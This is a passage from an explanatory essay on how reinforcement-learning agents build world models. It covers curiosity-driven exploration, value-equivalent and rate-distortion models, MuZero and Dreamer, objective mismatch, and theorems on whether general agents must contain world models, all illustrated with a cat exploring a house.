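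Seeking novelty can also produce worse data than acting at random. With a simulated robot arm, random movements beat all eight exploration methods. The curious agents covered more of the arm's possible movements, but they spent their time in odd positions outside the area where the tasks took place.

### Where these methods stand

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 exploration drives and three kinds of world model. Some drives reward the agent for prediction error or uncertainty, some for visiting rare situations, and others for producing outcomes it can reliably tell apart. The researchers prevented the drives from directly changing the world model's training, so a drive could affect the model only through the data the agent collected.

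Curiosity about errors and uncertainty worked best overall, though no single drive was best everywhere. On 25 control tasks in which the agents sensed their bodies directly, many matched agents trained with the task's rewards. But in Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, the best drive reached only 51% of the reward-trained agent's score, and many others were no better than random exploration.

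Exploration was more useful when the agent could also practise. After 5 million steps of exploring Craftax and 500,000 steps of practice for points, the best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that had only the practice. An agent learning from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well. For this one goal, exploring first therefore took more experience in total, 5.5 million steps instead of 3.1 million. If a second goal were equally hard and benefited equally, exploring first would take slightly less in total, 6 million steps instead of 6.2 million. The extra experience needed to explore first is far less than the worst-case factor of S, but the agent's plans also come with no guarantee.

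Keller and colleagues also found a sign that the Craftax models had gaps. Agents that trained longer inside a fixed model before practising in the real game learned less from that practice. The researchers suggest that the model predicted familiar situations well but not the ones needed for further progress, so extra training committed the agents to what they already knew.

### The noise problem

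An agent that seeks prediction errors can get stuck on something it can never predict. Suppose a cat can watch a door that always opens when pushed or a wind chime that rings at random half the time. If it first gives each event a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 for both. As the cat learns, its loss for the door falls towards zero, but its loss for the chime stays at 0.69. If it found prediction errors rewarding, it would soon keep listening to the chime instead of learning about the rest of the house.

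Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that can't stop watching static on a television. Haber and colleagues pointed out a less obvious version. When their agent pressed an object straight into the floor, the object didn't move, so the images didn't show how much force the agent had used. They tried a method meant to avoid such traps, but were unsure whether it fully worked.

Disagreement between networks is a better guide to exploration than prediction error. With enough data, Plan2Explore's five networks would all learn that the chime rings half the time, and the reward for listening to it would disappear. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) argue that methods of this kind can waste a lot of experience before their networks agree, and say this problem is still unsolved. Their method rewards learning progress instead. A second network estimates how large the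 world model's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error, with both on a logarithmic scale. Once the cat had learned how often the chime rings, it would stop making progress and get no more reward for listening.

Hou and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a car in a valley, adding an action that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. This noise reduced the share of possible situations that their agent visited by 12%, from 76.5% to 67.0%. An agent that sought disagreement visited more without the noise, but its share fell by 33%, from 91.2% to 61.0%. The share fell by 86% for an agent that sought prediction errors in learned features. Results varied widely between the five runs, so the new method's advantage over disagreement under noise is uncertain. The new method also did well in a simulated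 maze with a wall of flickering pixels.

### What "goal-free" can mean

A curious agent still has a goal in the sense that it ranks outcomes. It prefers a surprising room to a familiar one, and this preference determines d, the share of its data that comes from each situation, just as hunger did for the cat. Jin and colleagues' agent also pursues rewards the whole time it explores, since it invents a reward for every state and step.

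These agents' data are goal-free in the sense that the agents would have collected the same data whichever goal someone *later* named. This is enough for data independence and content independence between two cats that explore in the same way, one of which will later want food and the other warmth. But their shared model isn't neutral, because cats that explored for different reasons could end up with different models. The curious robot arms show that a particular kind of curiosity can be poor preparation for some later goals.

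People's curiosity is selective too. Keller and colleagues cite experiments in which infants investigated objects that seemed to break the laws of physics, and preschoolers preferred to play with toys whose workings were unclear. Learning progress also depends on the learner, because a larger model may be able to learn a pattern that looks like noise to a small one.

Jin and colleagues' method comes closest to neutrality between goals, because it covers every significant state well enough for any reward. But somebody has to decide what counts as a state, and the experience required grows with the square of the number of states. A designer who can't collect that much experience, or whose model can't hold that much detail, has to favour some parts of the world over others, and needs at least a rough idea of the later goals to choose them well.

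## What does a world model leave out when its capacity is limited?

Millidge doesn't expect most agents to separate their world models fully from their goals, because preparing for every goal takes memory and computing time as well as experience. To be ready for any goal, an agent has to store information it doesn't need for its present goal and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal.

One shortcut is to replace planning with a learned policy or set of values. Many agents do this because working out the consequences of every option at every step is slow, but they lose some flexibility. A more drastic shortcut is to leave information out of the representation altogether, which means it can't be recovered from the network later. Networks that learn only from reward tend to do this.

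How separate a real system's world model is from its goals depends on how steeply the resources required rise as the model becomes more general. Millidge thinks this could determine whether the future contains a few very general AI systems or a huge number of small, specialised ones.

One reader replied that the argument does not affect the orthogonality thesis. That is right, because the thesis is about which minds are possible and the argument is about reusability.

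### A corridor with coloured walls

Suppose a cat lives in a corridor with ten positions, where a lamp gives the walls one of eight colours. The cat can step left or right. If it tries to step left from the left-hand end, it stays in place but presses a switch that changes the walls to the next colour. There are 10 × 8 = 80 combinations of position and colour, so a complete world model needs 80 states. A table with a row for each state and action and a column for each next state would have 80 × 2 × 80 = 12,800 entries.

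If the cat only wants to reach a bowl at the right-hand end, the colour makes no difference to any plan. A model with ten states, one per position, gives equally good plans, and its table has only 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 entries. The small model still works if someone moves the bowl.

But suppose the cat's goal changes to making the walls green. The small model doesn't represent colour, so the planner can't tell good plans from bad ones. With the complete model, the planner would send the cat to press the switch, at most seven times. The cat with the small model may have watched the walls change a thousand times, but unless it kept a record of what it saw, it has to learn about colour from scratch.

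Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when an omission like this is harmless. Many planners work by repeatedly updating a value function, v, which estimates the future reward to expect from each state. For a policy π, the update is:

T v(s) = Σ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

An update sets the value of state s to the expected immediate reward, r, plus the expected value of the next state, s′, discounted by γ. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in those sets.

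Suppose γ is 0.9 and a value function gives the right-hand end of the corridor a value of 1. When the cat steps right from the ninth position, any model that correctly predicts its new position gives an update of 0.9, whatever the model predicts about the walls. A second value function gives green walls a value of 1 and other colours 0. When the cat presses the switch and green is the next colour, the true model gives an update of 0.9, but a model in which the switch does nothing gives 0. These two models are equivalent for goals about position but not for goals about colour.

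Adding policies or value functions to the sets can only reduce the number of equivalent models. When the value functions depend only on position, an equivalent model must predict the cat's next position correctly for each of the 160 combinations of state and action. But it can divide the probability among the eight colours in any way, which leaves seven free numbers for each combination, or 1,120 in total.

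Grimm and colleagues prove that with S states and A actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions leave at most S(SA − mk) free numbers in the model. This limit reaches zero when m equals A and k equals S. If every possible policy and value function is included, only the true model qualifies, so an agent that can't represent the true model has no qualifying model.

A few value functions can represent many goals, because models that give the same results for several value functions also give the same results for any weighted sum of them. In the corridor, ten value functions, one for each position, are enough for every goal about position. A designer who knows that all later goals will be about position can therefore leave out colour without knowing where the bowl will be.

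To learn such a model, Grimm and colleagues replace the predictive loss with the difference between the model's updates and the true ones, summed over the chosen policies and value functions. They deliberately give up rule independence, since the value functions normally depend on the reward. They compared the two losses on a maze with four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. Both methods learned from the same randomly collected data, with limits on the models' capacity.

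The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and their advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited. All the models learned from the same data, so the advantage came from the loss function. But the experiments tested the models only on the tasks they were trained for, so they didn't measure how much this specialisation would hurt performance if the goal changed.

### Choosing what to leave out

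Sometimes an agent lacks the capacity to model everything that matters to its goal. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) describes an agent that plays many games at once, with each of its actions applying to all of them. The first game gives a reward of up to 1 per step, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3 and so on. Misunderstanding the thousandth game lowers the agent's reward by at most 0.001 per step, so an agent with limited capacity should learn the first games well and ignore the much later ones.

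They find the cut-off using rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how far something can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy:

R(D) = min I(M; M̃), subject to E[d(M, M̃)] ≤ D

M is the real environment, about which the agent is uncertain, and M̃ is a simplified version of it. I(M; M̃) is their mutual information, which measures how much information the simplified version contains about the real one. In one form of the theory, the distortion d is the largest squared difference between the two environments in the value of any action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. R(D) is the least information the agent can retain while keeping the expected distortion at or below D.

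If the cat in the corridor wants food, mistaking green for blue adds nothing to d, so the model that uses the least information contains none about colour. The same mistake adds a lot to d if the cat wants green walls. In a more general form of the theory, d compares updates across a set of policies and a set of value functions, as Grimm and colleagues do. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that narrowing either set never increases the information needed.

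Arumugam and Van Roy's agent uses Thompson sampling, but it simplifies each environment it samples before acting on it. This gives the agent less to learn, but can lower its expected reward per episode by up to 2(H + 1)√D, where H is the number of steps. For episodes of ten steps and a D of 0.0001, that is at most 0.22 out of a possible 10. A designer can also start with a fixed number of bits and look for the most accurate model that fits. The guarantee for the agent's total loss assumes a limit on how much reward it gives up for each bit it learns. Arumugam and Van Roy leave establishing that limit to later work.

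Two cats could therefore explore the whole corridor together for years and still end up with different models, because each would use its limited memory for the details it must get right to achieve its own goal.

### MuZero and unfamiliar plans

The world model of DeepMind's agent MuZero is focused on the agent's goal. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero turns its observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. For each action MuZero considers, the model predicts the next hidden state and the reward. It also predicts a policy and a value from every hidden state. Using this model, MuZero scored 713,387 in the Atari game Alien, compared with 6,371 for a human player.

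MuZero's training loss combines three errors: the differences between predicted and actual rewards, between predicted values and estimates based on later rewards, and between the predicted policy and the moves its planner explored most. Nothing in the loss compares the hidden state with what the agent sees next. If MuZero were trained to find the bowl in the coloured corridor, representing the colour of the walls would not reduce this loss.

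In theory, driving a simplified form of this loss to zero would produce a value-equivalent model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close real agents come. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the game would actually give.

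The predictions were accurate over very short sequences but became less accurate as the sequences got longer, even when the agents followed their usual policies. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model tended to be at predicting the reward. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. Such errors can prevent planning from finding a better policy, because planning uses the model's predictions to compare policies.

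MuZero's planner normally favours actions that the learned policy recommends. He and colleagues removed this preference and had the planner estimate long-term results by simulating random actions inside the model. The planner then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In the pole-balancing task it had some success, but did far worse than the same planner using the true rules of the game. Restoring the preference helped because it kept the planner close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. This makes changing the goal difficult for two reasons. The model is least reliable for the unfamiliar plans that a new goal may require, and the old policy steers the planner towards plans for the old goal.

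But He and colleagues tested unfamiliar policies, not new rewards. They also had no comparison group trained to predict observations, so we can't tell how much of the error came from the loss and how much from data the agents had gathered while pursuing a reward. They suspect that a model trained to predict more would generalise better when data are scarce.

Some later systems add such predictions. A textbook survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains that EfficientZero extends MuZero's loss with the squared difference between the predicted next hidden state and the one computed from the next observation. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a paper on a robot-control system, found that a version of its world model that predicted only value was the fastest but predicted value less accurately. Learning to predict other things about the world can therefore help even an agent with a single goal.

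### Prediction has priorities too

A world model with limited capacity has to leave something out, even when its loss is purely predictive and contains no goal. Training favours whatever information reduces the loss most.

Suppose the corridor walls now change colour by themselves at every step, in a fixed order that affects nothing else. Each morning, food appears at the opposite end from the day before. The cat's model has room to remember either the last colour or yesterday's feeding place, but not both. Remembering the colour reduces the predictive loss by log 8, or about 2.08, at every step, which adds up to 20.8 over a morning of ten steps. Remembering the feeding place reduces it by log 2, or about 0.69, once a morning. The best predictive model would therefore keep track of the colour, even if the cat was never given a goal for which colour mattered.

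If the colours changed at random, remembering the last one would not help the model predict the next, and it would do better to remember the food. What a model should remember first depends on how much the information can reduce the loss, not on how large the loss is. This favours regular and frequent patterns. In a model that reconstructs images, it also favours large objects, because they fill more pixels.

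Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, faced this problem when they designed DreamerV3, the third generation of the Dreamer agent. Complex scenes contain details that are "unnecessary for control", while in games with simple graphics a few pixels can matter a lot. Earlier world models needed different settings for the two cases. DreamerV3 uses one setting for both and stops training its representation to be more predictable once it is predictable enough.

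LeCun's JEPA avoids part of the problem by leaving out unpredictable details, but predictability is not the same as usefulness. A light that flashes once a second is easy to predict and may never matter. A driver has good reason to care about a pedestrian even when the pedestrian's next step is hard to predict.

### What Dreamer learns from

DreamerV3 learns from both kinds of signal at once. The main part of its world model's loss is

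−log p(x | z) − log p(r | z) − log p(c | z)

where z is the model's internal state, x is the observation, r is the reward and c records whether the episode continues. Further terms train the model to predict its own next state. The first term would be the same whatever the agent's goal, but the second depends on the reward. Both can change the same representation, so Dreamer is an example of the shared parameters that let learning about feelings affect learning about everything else.

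In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the same work, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) separated the two influences on 14 tasks. They stopped errors about reward and value from changing the representation in one version of the agent, and errors about observations from changing it in another. They found that Dreamer's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, whereas most earlier algorithms had relied on reward and value.

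This complicates the argument about limited capacity, which implies that an agent would do better without having to learn information unrelated to its goal. Rewards are often rare, while every observation provides something to learn from. In Minecraft, DreamerV3's main rewards were for 12 milestones on the way to finding a diamond, in episodes of up to 36,000 steps. Every trained Dreamer agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, though by the end they were still finding diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. When a model has enough capacity, learning about the world in general can be a more efficient way to pursue even a single goal.

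After the same amount of play, MuZero scored higher than Dreamer in Breakout (799 to 384) but lower in Frostbite (17,087 to 41,888). The two agents differ in too many other ways for these scores to show which loss is better.

The 14-task experiment also measured each agent's success only at the goal for which it had collected its data. In Sekar and colleagues' cheetah experiment, an earlier version of Dreamer was not reusable even though it reconstructed observations.

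### Better predictions, worse plans

If a model's training favours different details from those the agent needs, improving its predictions may not improve the agent's plans. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared the accuracy of 1,000 models of a pole-balancing task and 2,400 models of a simulated cheetah with the rewards a planner earned using them. Models that were more accurate on data from expert behaviour tended to produce higher rewards, but accuracy across the full range of possible situations had no clear relationship to reward.

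They then adjusted the last layer of one of the pole-balancing models, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the planner's reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's average log probability for the test data improved slightly. Most of the planned actions barely changed, but a small change at one critical moment was enough to tip the pole over.

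This can happen because the predictive loss is an average over the data, while a planner needs accurate predictions for the particular plans it compares. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the largest gap between predicted and true cost among those plans limits how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one. If that gap is at most δ, the plan with the lowest predicted cost has a true cost at most 2δ above that of the best plan.

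A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose a cat compares 100 plans, and its model is exactly right about 99 of them but predicts that the other, which is worthless, will lead to a feast. The cat will choose the worthless plan every time because it looks best. The goal also affects which errors are dangerous, because it determines how good each plan is. A mistake about the color of the walls wouldn't matter to a hungry cat, but it would ruin the plans of a cat that wanted the walls to be green.

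Researchers have since found the mismatch in many kinds of world model. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that in Lunar Lander, a model's predictions kept improving during training while the rewards from planning with it sometimes rose and then collapsed. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) argues that JEPA models show the same mismatch. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that developers repeat the mistake when they judge video models mainly by how realistic the video looks.

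A model can pass an explicit test and still fail in use. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines programs that language models write to simulate games. A program can match every move in a test sample but lose because the sample missed a rule. For example, a rule that affects one move in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of not coming up in 1,000 independently chosen moves. If that rule decides who wins, leaving it out could matter more than everything the program gets right.

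Researchers have also questioned whether language-model agents trained to predict the results of their actions improve because they predict better. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compared agents trained on correct observations with agents trained on mismatched observations or random rewards. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, higher prediction accuracy did not necessarily lead to more success. Across three benchmarks, better prediction alone could not explain the agents' gains.

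Most remedies bring the goal back into training. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to situations close to an expert's path, which helped the planner when data were limited. But the method requires someone to know a good path in advance, and when the data stayed too close to that path, the planner handled small deviations poorly. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many later attempts to align prediction and control.

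A specialised model may be sensible for an agent that will only have one task. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable in that case but becomes critical when the environment changes. A change of goal poses a similar problem. *AnyGoal* (2026) introduces a benchmark that gives world models new goals involving only the kinds of situations and actions covered by their training data, so missing data can't explain a failure.

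Designers can also make specialisation harder by training an agent for many goals at once. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate world model.

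## Do agents with different goals end up with the same model anyway?

Wide exploration and ample capacity can make two agents' world models converge, but both take a lot of resources. There are two arguments for thinking that the models of capable agents converge even if no one designs them to. One is that an agent can't succeed at many different goals without an accurate model, and accurate models of the same world must match. The other is that the world has a structure that any good predictor would find, whatever its goals.

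### The good regulator theorem

The argument from competence goes back to cybernetics, the study of control systems. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same.

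Suppose a heating controller sometimes chooses high on freezing days, which brings the room to 20 degrees, and sometimes low, which leaves it at 17. If the room is at 20 degrees more often than 17 over the whole year, always choosing high on freezing days would make the temperature more predictable. The best controller therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. If two responses lead to the same outcome, the simplest controller uses only one of them. Its response then depends only on the state of the system, and Conant and Ashby count any such controller as a model.

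That is a weak sense of "model". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, points out that a device that copied its input would qualify, however complicated the system was. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly. Wentworth shows how to remove that assumption, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows for noise. But these versions show only that the best simple regulator behaves as if it first estimated the state and then acted on the estimate, which it might not do internally.

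Some successful regulators seem to have no model. Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks without one. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of its surroundings, but in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth notes that they represent it mathematically as a simple dynamical system. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. Because this interpretation is always available, we can't use it to determine whether two agents have learned the same things.

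### An agent that doesn't know its task yet

Wentworth's main repair adds a delay. The agent receives some information, decides what to remember, and only later finds out which task it faces. For example, a cat might explore a house in the morning and discover in the afternoon whether it is hungry or cold.

Wentworth assumes that the agent always acts optimally and stores as little information as it can while doing so. The possible tasks must also vary enough that, whenever two sets of morning observations would justify different beliefs about the house, at least one task has a different best strategy under each. The agent then has to remember exactly its Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each possible state of the house given what it saw. If it stored less, it would sometimes choose badly, and anything more would waste memory. It can encode the posterior in any form.

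If the only possible task were finding food, the cat could forget where the radiators were, just as a value-equivalent model can leave out the colour of the walls. Wentworth's result therefore implies that what an agent stores depends on the range of goals it might have. Two agents that prepare for the same wide range of goals, with the same observations and prior beliefs, will store the same thing.

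The theorem does not cover which observations an agent makes. A cat that never entered the cellar in the morning would have a valid posterior for the house, but the part about the cellar would still be its initial guess.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that a broadly competent agent must have an accurate model, not just a tidy summary of its observations. They assume a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent always knows the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

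A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. An agent can also have the goal of completing a sequence of simple goals, or any one of several sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best policy would. The agent must also be deterministic, always doing the same thing given the same history and goal. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how it was trained or what is inside it.

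Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose each push opens the kitchen door with probability P, and a cat can achieve its goal in either of two ways. It can sit down first and then have the door open at most r times in 50 pushes, or miaow first and then have it open more than r times. The cat can take as long as it likes to return to the door between pushes, so its chance of success depends only on its first action and P. A competent cat will choose the first action that goes with the more likely outcome.

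An observer can ask for the cat's first action at every value of r from 0 to 50. If P is 0.75, a perfect cat miaows for every r up to 37 and sits from 38 onwards, because the door is more likely than not to open at least 38 times. The observer can work out from that switch alone, without anyone pushing the door, that P is between about 0.748 and 0.768.

An imperfect agent might switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can still estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

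|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P̂ is the estimate. Each push uses up two steps of depth, one for pushing the door and one for the result, so a depth of 101 allows for the cat's first action and 50 pushes. When δ is 0, the bound equals √(P(1 − P)/50), which is the standard error from counting how often the door opened in 50 real pushes.

| True probability P | Perfect agent, depth 101 | Perfect agent, depth 1,001 | Agent that succeeds 10% as often as the best, depth 101 |
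|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is larger than the probability itself. The door example shows why. If the door opened on only one push in a hundred, it would stay shut through all 50 pushes about 60% of the time. A perfect cat would therefore bet on it never opening, just as it would if the door were nailed shut. An agent has the least need to understand rare events, unless it plans very far ahead or must meet a very high standard.

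Greater goal depth can compensate for a lower success rate. If one agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy at goals of depth 1,001, and another is perfect at depth 101, the bound guarantees the same minimum accuracy for both agents' world models. The bound is also loose for perfect agents, because as goal depth n increases, their errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

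An agent with only immediate goals needs no such knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy does not narrow down the value of any single transition probability. A cat that wants to get through a door on its next push needs to know only which door opens more often. It would choose the same door whether the two opened 75% and 50% of the time or 2% and 1%.

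### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The recovery method used only the agents' choices.

Asking about deeper goals reduced the average error in the recovered probabilities much more when the agent was well trained. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the least training tested, going from depth 10 to depth 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because their beliefs were wrong to begin with. For agents with 10,000 steps, the most training tested, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and stayed there up to depth 600.

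Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. But they had explicit world models and used them to plan, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model known to be there, not that an agent trained without one would develop it. The agents also learned from data generated by random behaviour, so their goals couldn't bias what they learned.

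### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extension requires such an agent to succeed more than half as often as the best policy, because an agent that tossed a coin between sitting and miaowing would always achieve at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

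Cifuentes also showed that simple choices are enough to estimate P, the probability that the door opens, without complicated questions about how often something happens. The agent is offered a choice between the door opening r times in a row, which has probability P^r, and staying shut s times in a row, which has probability (1 − P)^s. If P is 0.75, four openings in a row (32%) are more likely than a single failure (25%), but five in a row (24%) are less likely. The agent's choices in these two cases place P between 0.72 and 0.76.

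The result holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in. The theorem is about what the agent must know if it succeeds, so it can hold even though a blindfolded cat would appear to have no way of learning the house. The cat also has no deadline. By wandering at random it will eventually push the kitchen door 50 times without realising it, so its only decision is whether to sit or miaow at the start. It has to know P to make that decision well. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. The result does fail if the goals are about what the agent observes instead of what is happening, since a cat for which every room looks the same can be perfect at those goals without knowing anything about the house.

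In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that an agent performs well on average, rather than competently at every goal, and considers bets on what the agent will observe. A simple bet reveals little, because a cat that bets on the door opening might think the chance is 60% or 90%. If the cat must choose between betting on the door and entering lotteries with various known odds, the odds at which it switches show how likely it thinks the door is to open. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, Nayebi's bound on the typical error is 0.05.

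### Which agents have to agree?

Two agents that meet Richens and colleagues' conditions must have similar knowledge. If both are perfect at every goal of depth 101, and each estimates a probability of 0.5 to within 0.07, their estimates can't be more than 0.14 apart. This is at least approximate content independence, and it holds however the agents learned.

But these agents can all pursue any goal in the same huge set and differ only in which one they are currently pursuing, so they don't really have different goals. The hungry cat that never entered the cellar doesn't contradict the theorem, because it would fail at goals involving the cellar and so wouldn't count as a general agent. An agent needs such knowledge to be competent at many goals, but it doesn't acquire it just by having one goal.

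The proof needs far fewer goals than the full set, because n well-chosen goals are enough for each transition. Nayebi puts the total for a whole world at roughly n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the house with 100 places and four possible moves, that is about 4 million goals at a depth of 101. Many animals, such as a cat, would probably have no reason to practise goals like having a door open at least 38 times in 50 pushes.

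*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no realistic agent is competent at everything. It proves that if a deterministic agent responds only to the current state and the goal, and is less than perfect, it will fall short by any chosen margin on some sufficiently deep goal. Such an agent's world model is accurate only for some parts of its environment. An agent that shops online, for example, may depend on a correct understanding of the login page and be completely wrong about pages it never uses.

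They therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on n goals that depend only on the chance of a certain door opening, the error in its implied estimate is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For a probability of 0.5 and n = 50, this is about 0.01 for a perfect agent and 0.04 for one that succeeds 90% as often as the best. The test doesn't cover other doors. The tester must also already know the true probability, so the test can confirm that an agent understands something, but the tester can't use it to learn about the world from the agent. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly proves that competence at a limited set of goals implies an accurate model of only the actions relevant to those goals.

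If agents' models are accurate only in parts, their goals can determine which parts. Nayebi proves that two agents' memories will match, apart from how they label things, if both agents do almost perfectly on the same set of tests and neither remembers distinctions that the tests don't require. The proof doesn't cover agents that face different tests, so their memories may differ. Nayebi writes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

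### Is the model really inside the agent?

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out a world model from an agent's policy. They acknowledge that this doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether the agent plans with it. The proof also doesn't show whether the model is a separate part that an engineer could remove, since the knowledge might be spread through the same parameters that determine the agent's actions. Zhu explains that a single network can both predict observations and choose actions, with no separate model for either.

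Memory provides somewhat better evidence about what is inside an agent. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that isn't told which of several worlds it is in. Suppose two houses have identical halls, but the food is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A cat with the same memories in both halls would behave the same way in both, so it would go wrong in at least one. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent close enough to optimal in both houses must have different memories when it reaches the hall. If the houses differ only in ways that never change the best action, the agent's memory doesn't have to record which house it is in. They also prove that if someone can use the memory to estimate accurately enough how well various test goals would go, they can also use it to reconstruct approximately what each action would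 do.

Even a complete set of transition probabilities leaves out some causal knowledge. Suppose a click in the pipes and a rise in temperature always happen together. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve any goal in the house without knowing whether one causes the other. It would need to know that only if the house changed, perhaps because a plumber silenced the pipes. Two perfect agents could therefore disagree about causes until something in their world changed.

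### Does the world have a structure that every learner finds?

The argument from structure doesn't require an agent to be good at many things. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most details of any system don't affect things far away from it, and that a small amount of information summarizes the ones that do. To predict where a thrown ball will land, a learner can ignore the ball's individual atoms and track its position, velocity and spin. If this is generally true, many kinds of learners should arrive at the same summaries, and these should be close to the concepts people already use.

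*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To measure how similar two networks were, the researchers took a set of pictures, found each picture's nearest neighbours according to each network, and counted how many neighbours the networks had in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. The researchers also compared vision networks that were given pictures with language models that were given the captions. Better language models were more similar to the vision networks.

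The similarity between vision and language was still low, reaching about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. With lists of ten neighbours chosen from a thousand pictures, that would be an average of 1.6 matches per list, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. They also thought systems built for one narrow purpose might be exceptions.

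Later work supports both sides. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that one language model's embeddings can be translated into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. That would be very hard if the two models had organised language in unrelated ways. But *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that two networks can draw the same picture with very different internal representations when one was produced by an open-ended search and the other by ordinary training.

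Nayebi suggests that the convergence Huh and colleagues observed could come from shared task demands. Networks that have to be good at the same tasks need to make the same distinctions, whether or not there is only one natural way to divide up the world. Nayebi cites work showing that artificial networks resemble brain areas for sight, hearing, movement and language, which fits either explanation. Researchers could test the two explanations by training equally capable networks on tasks that require different distinctions and seeing whether they still converge.

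The networks in these comparisons also learned from data that people chose. People photograph things they care about, often faces, and write captions about what they think is worth mentioning. A vision network and a language model might agree partly because the same human interests shaped both sets of training data. We therefore can't infer from these measurements how similar two models would be if agents with very different goals had collected the data.

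Even agents that share concepts can have different beliefs. The hungry cat and the cold cat could both divide the house into doors, rooms and radiators, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But the hungry cat believed that the upstairs door never opened, while the cold cat knew that it opened three times out of four. To plan, an agent needs to know what a door is and also what to expect when it pushes one. Comparisons of how networks group pictures don't test those expectations.

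### Would a baby learn about faces anyway?

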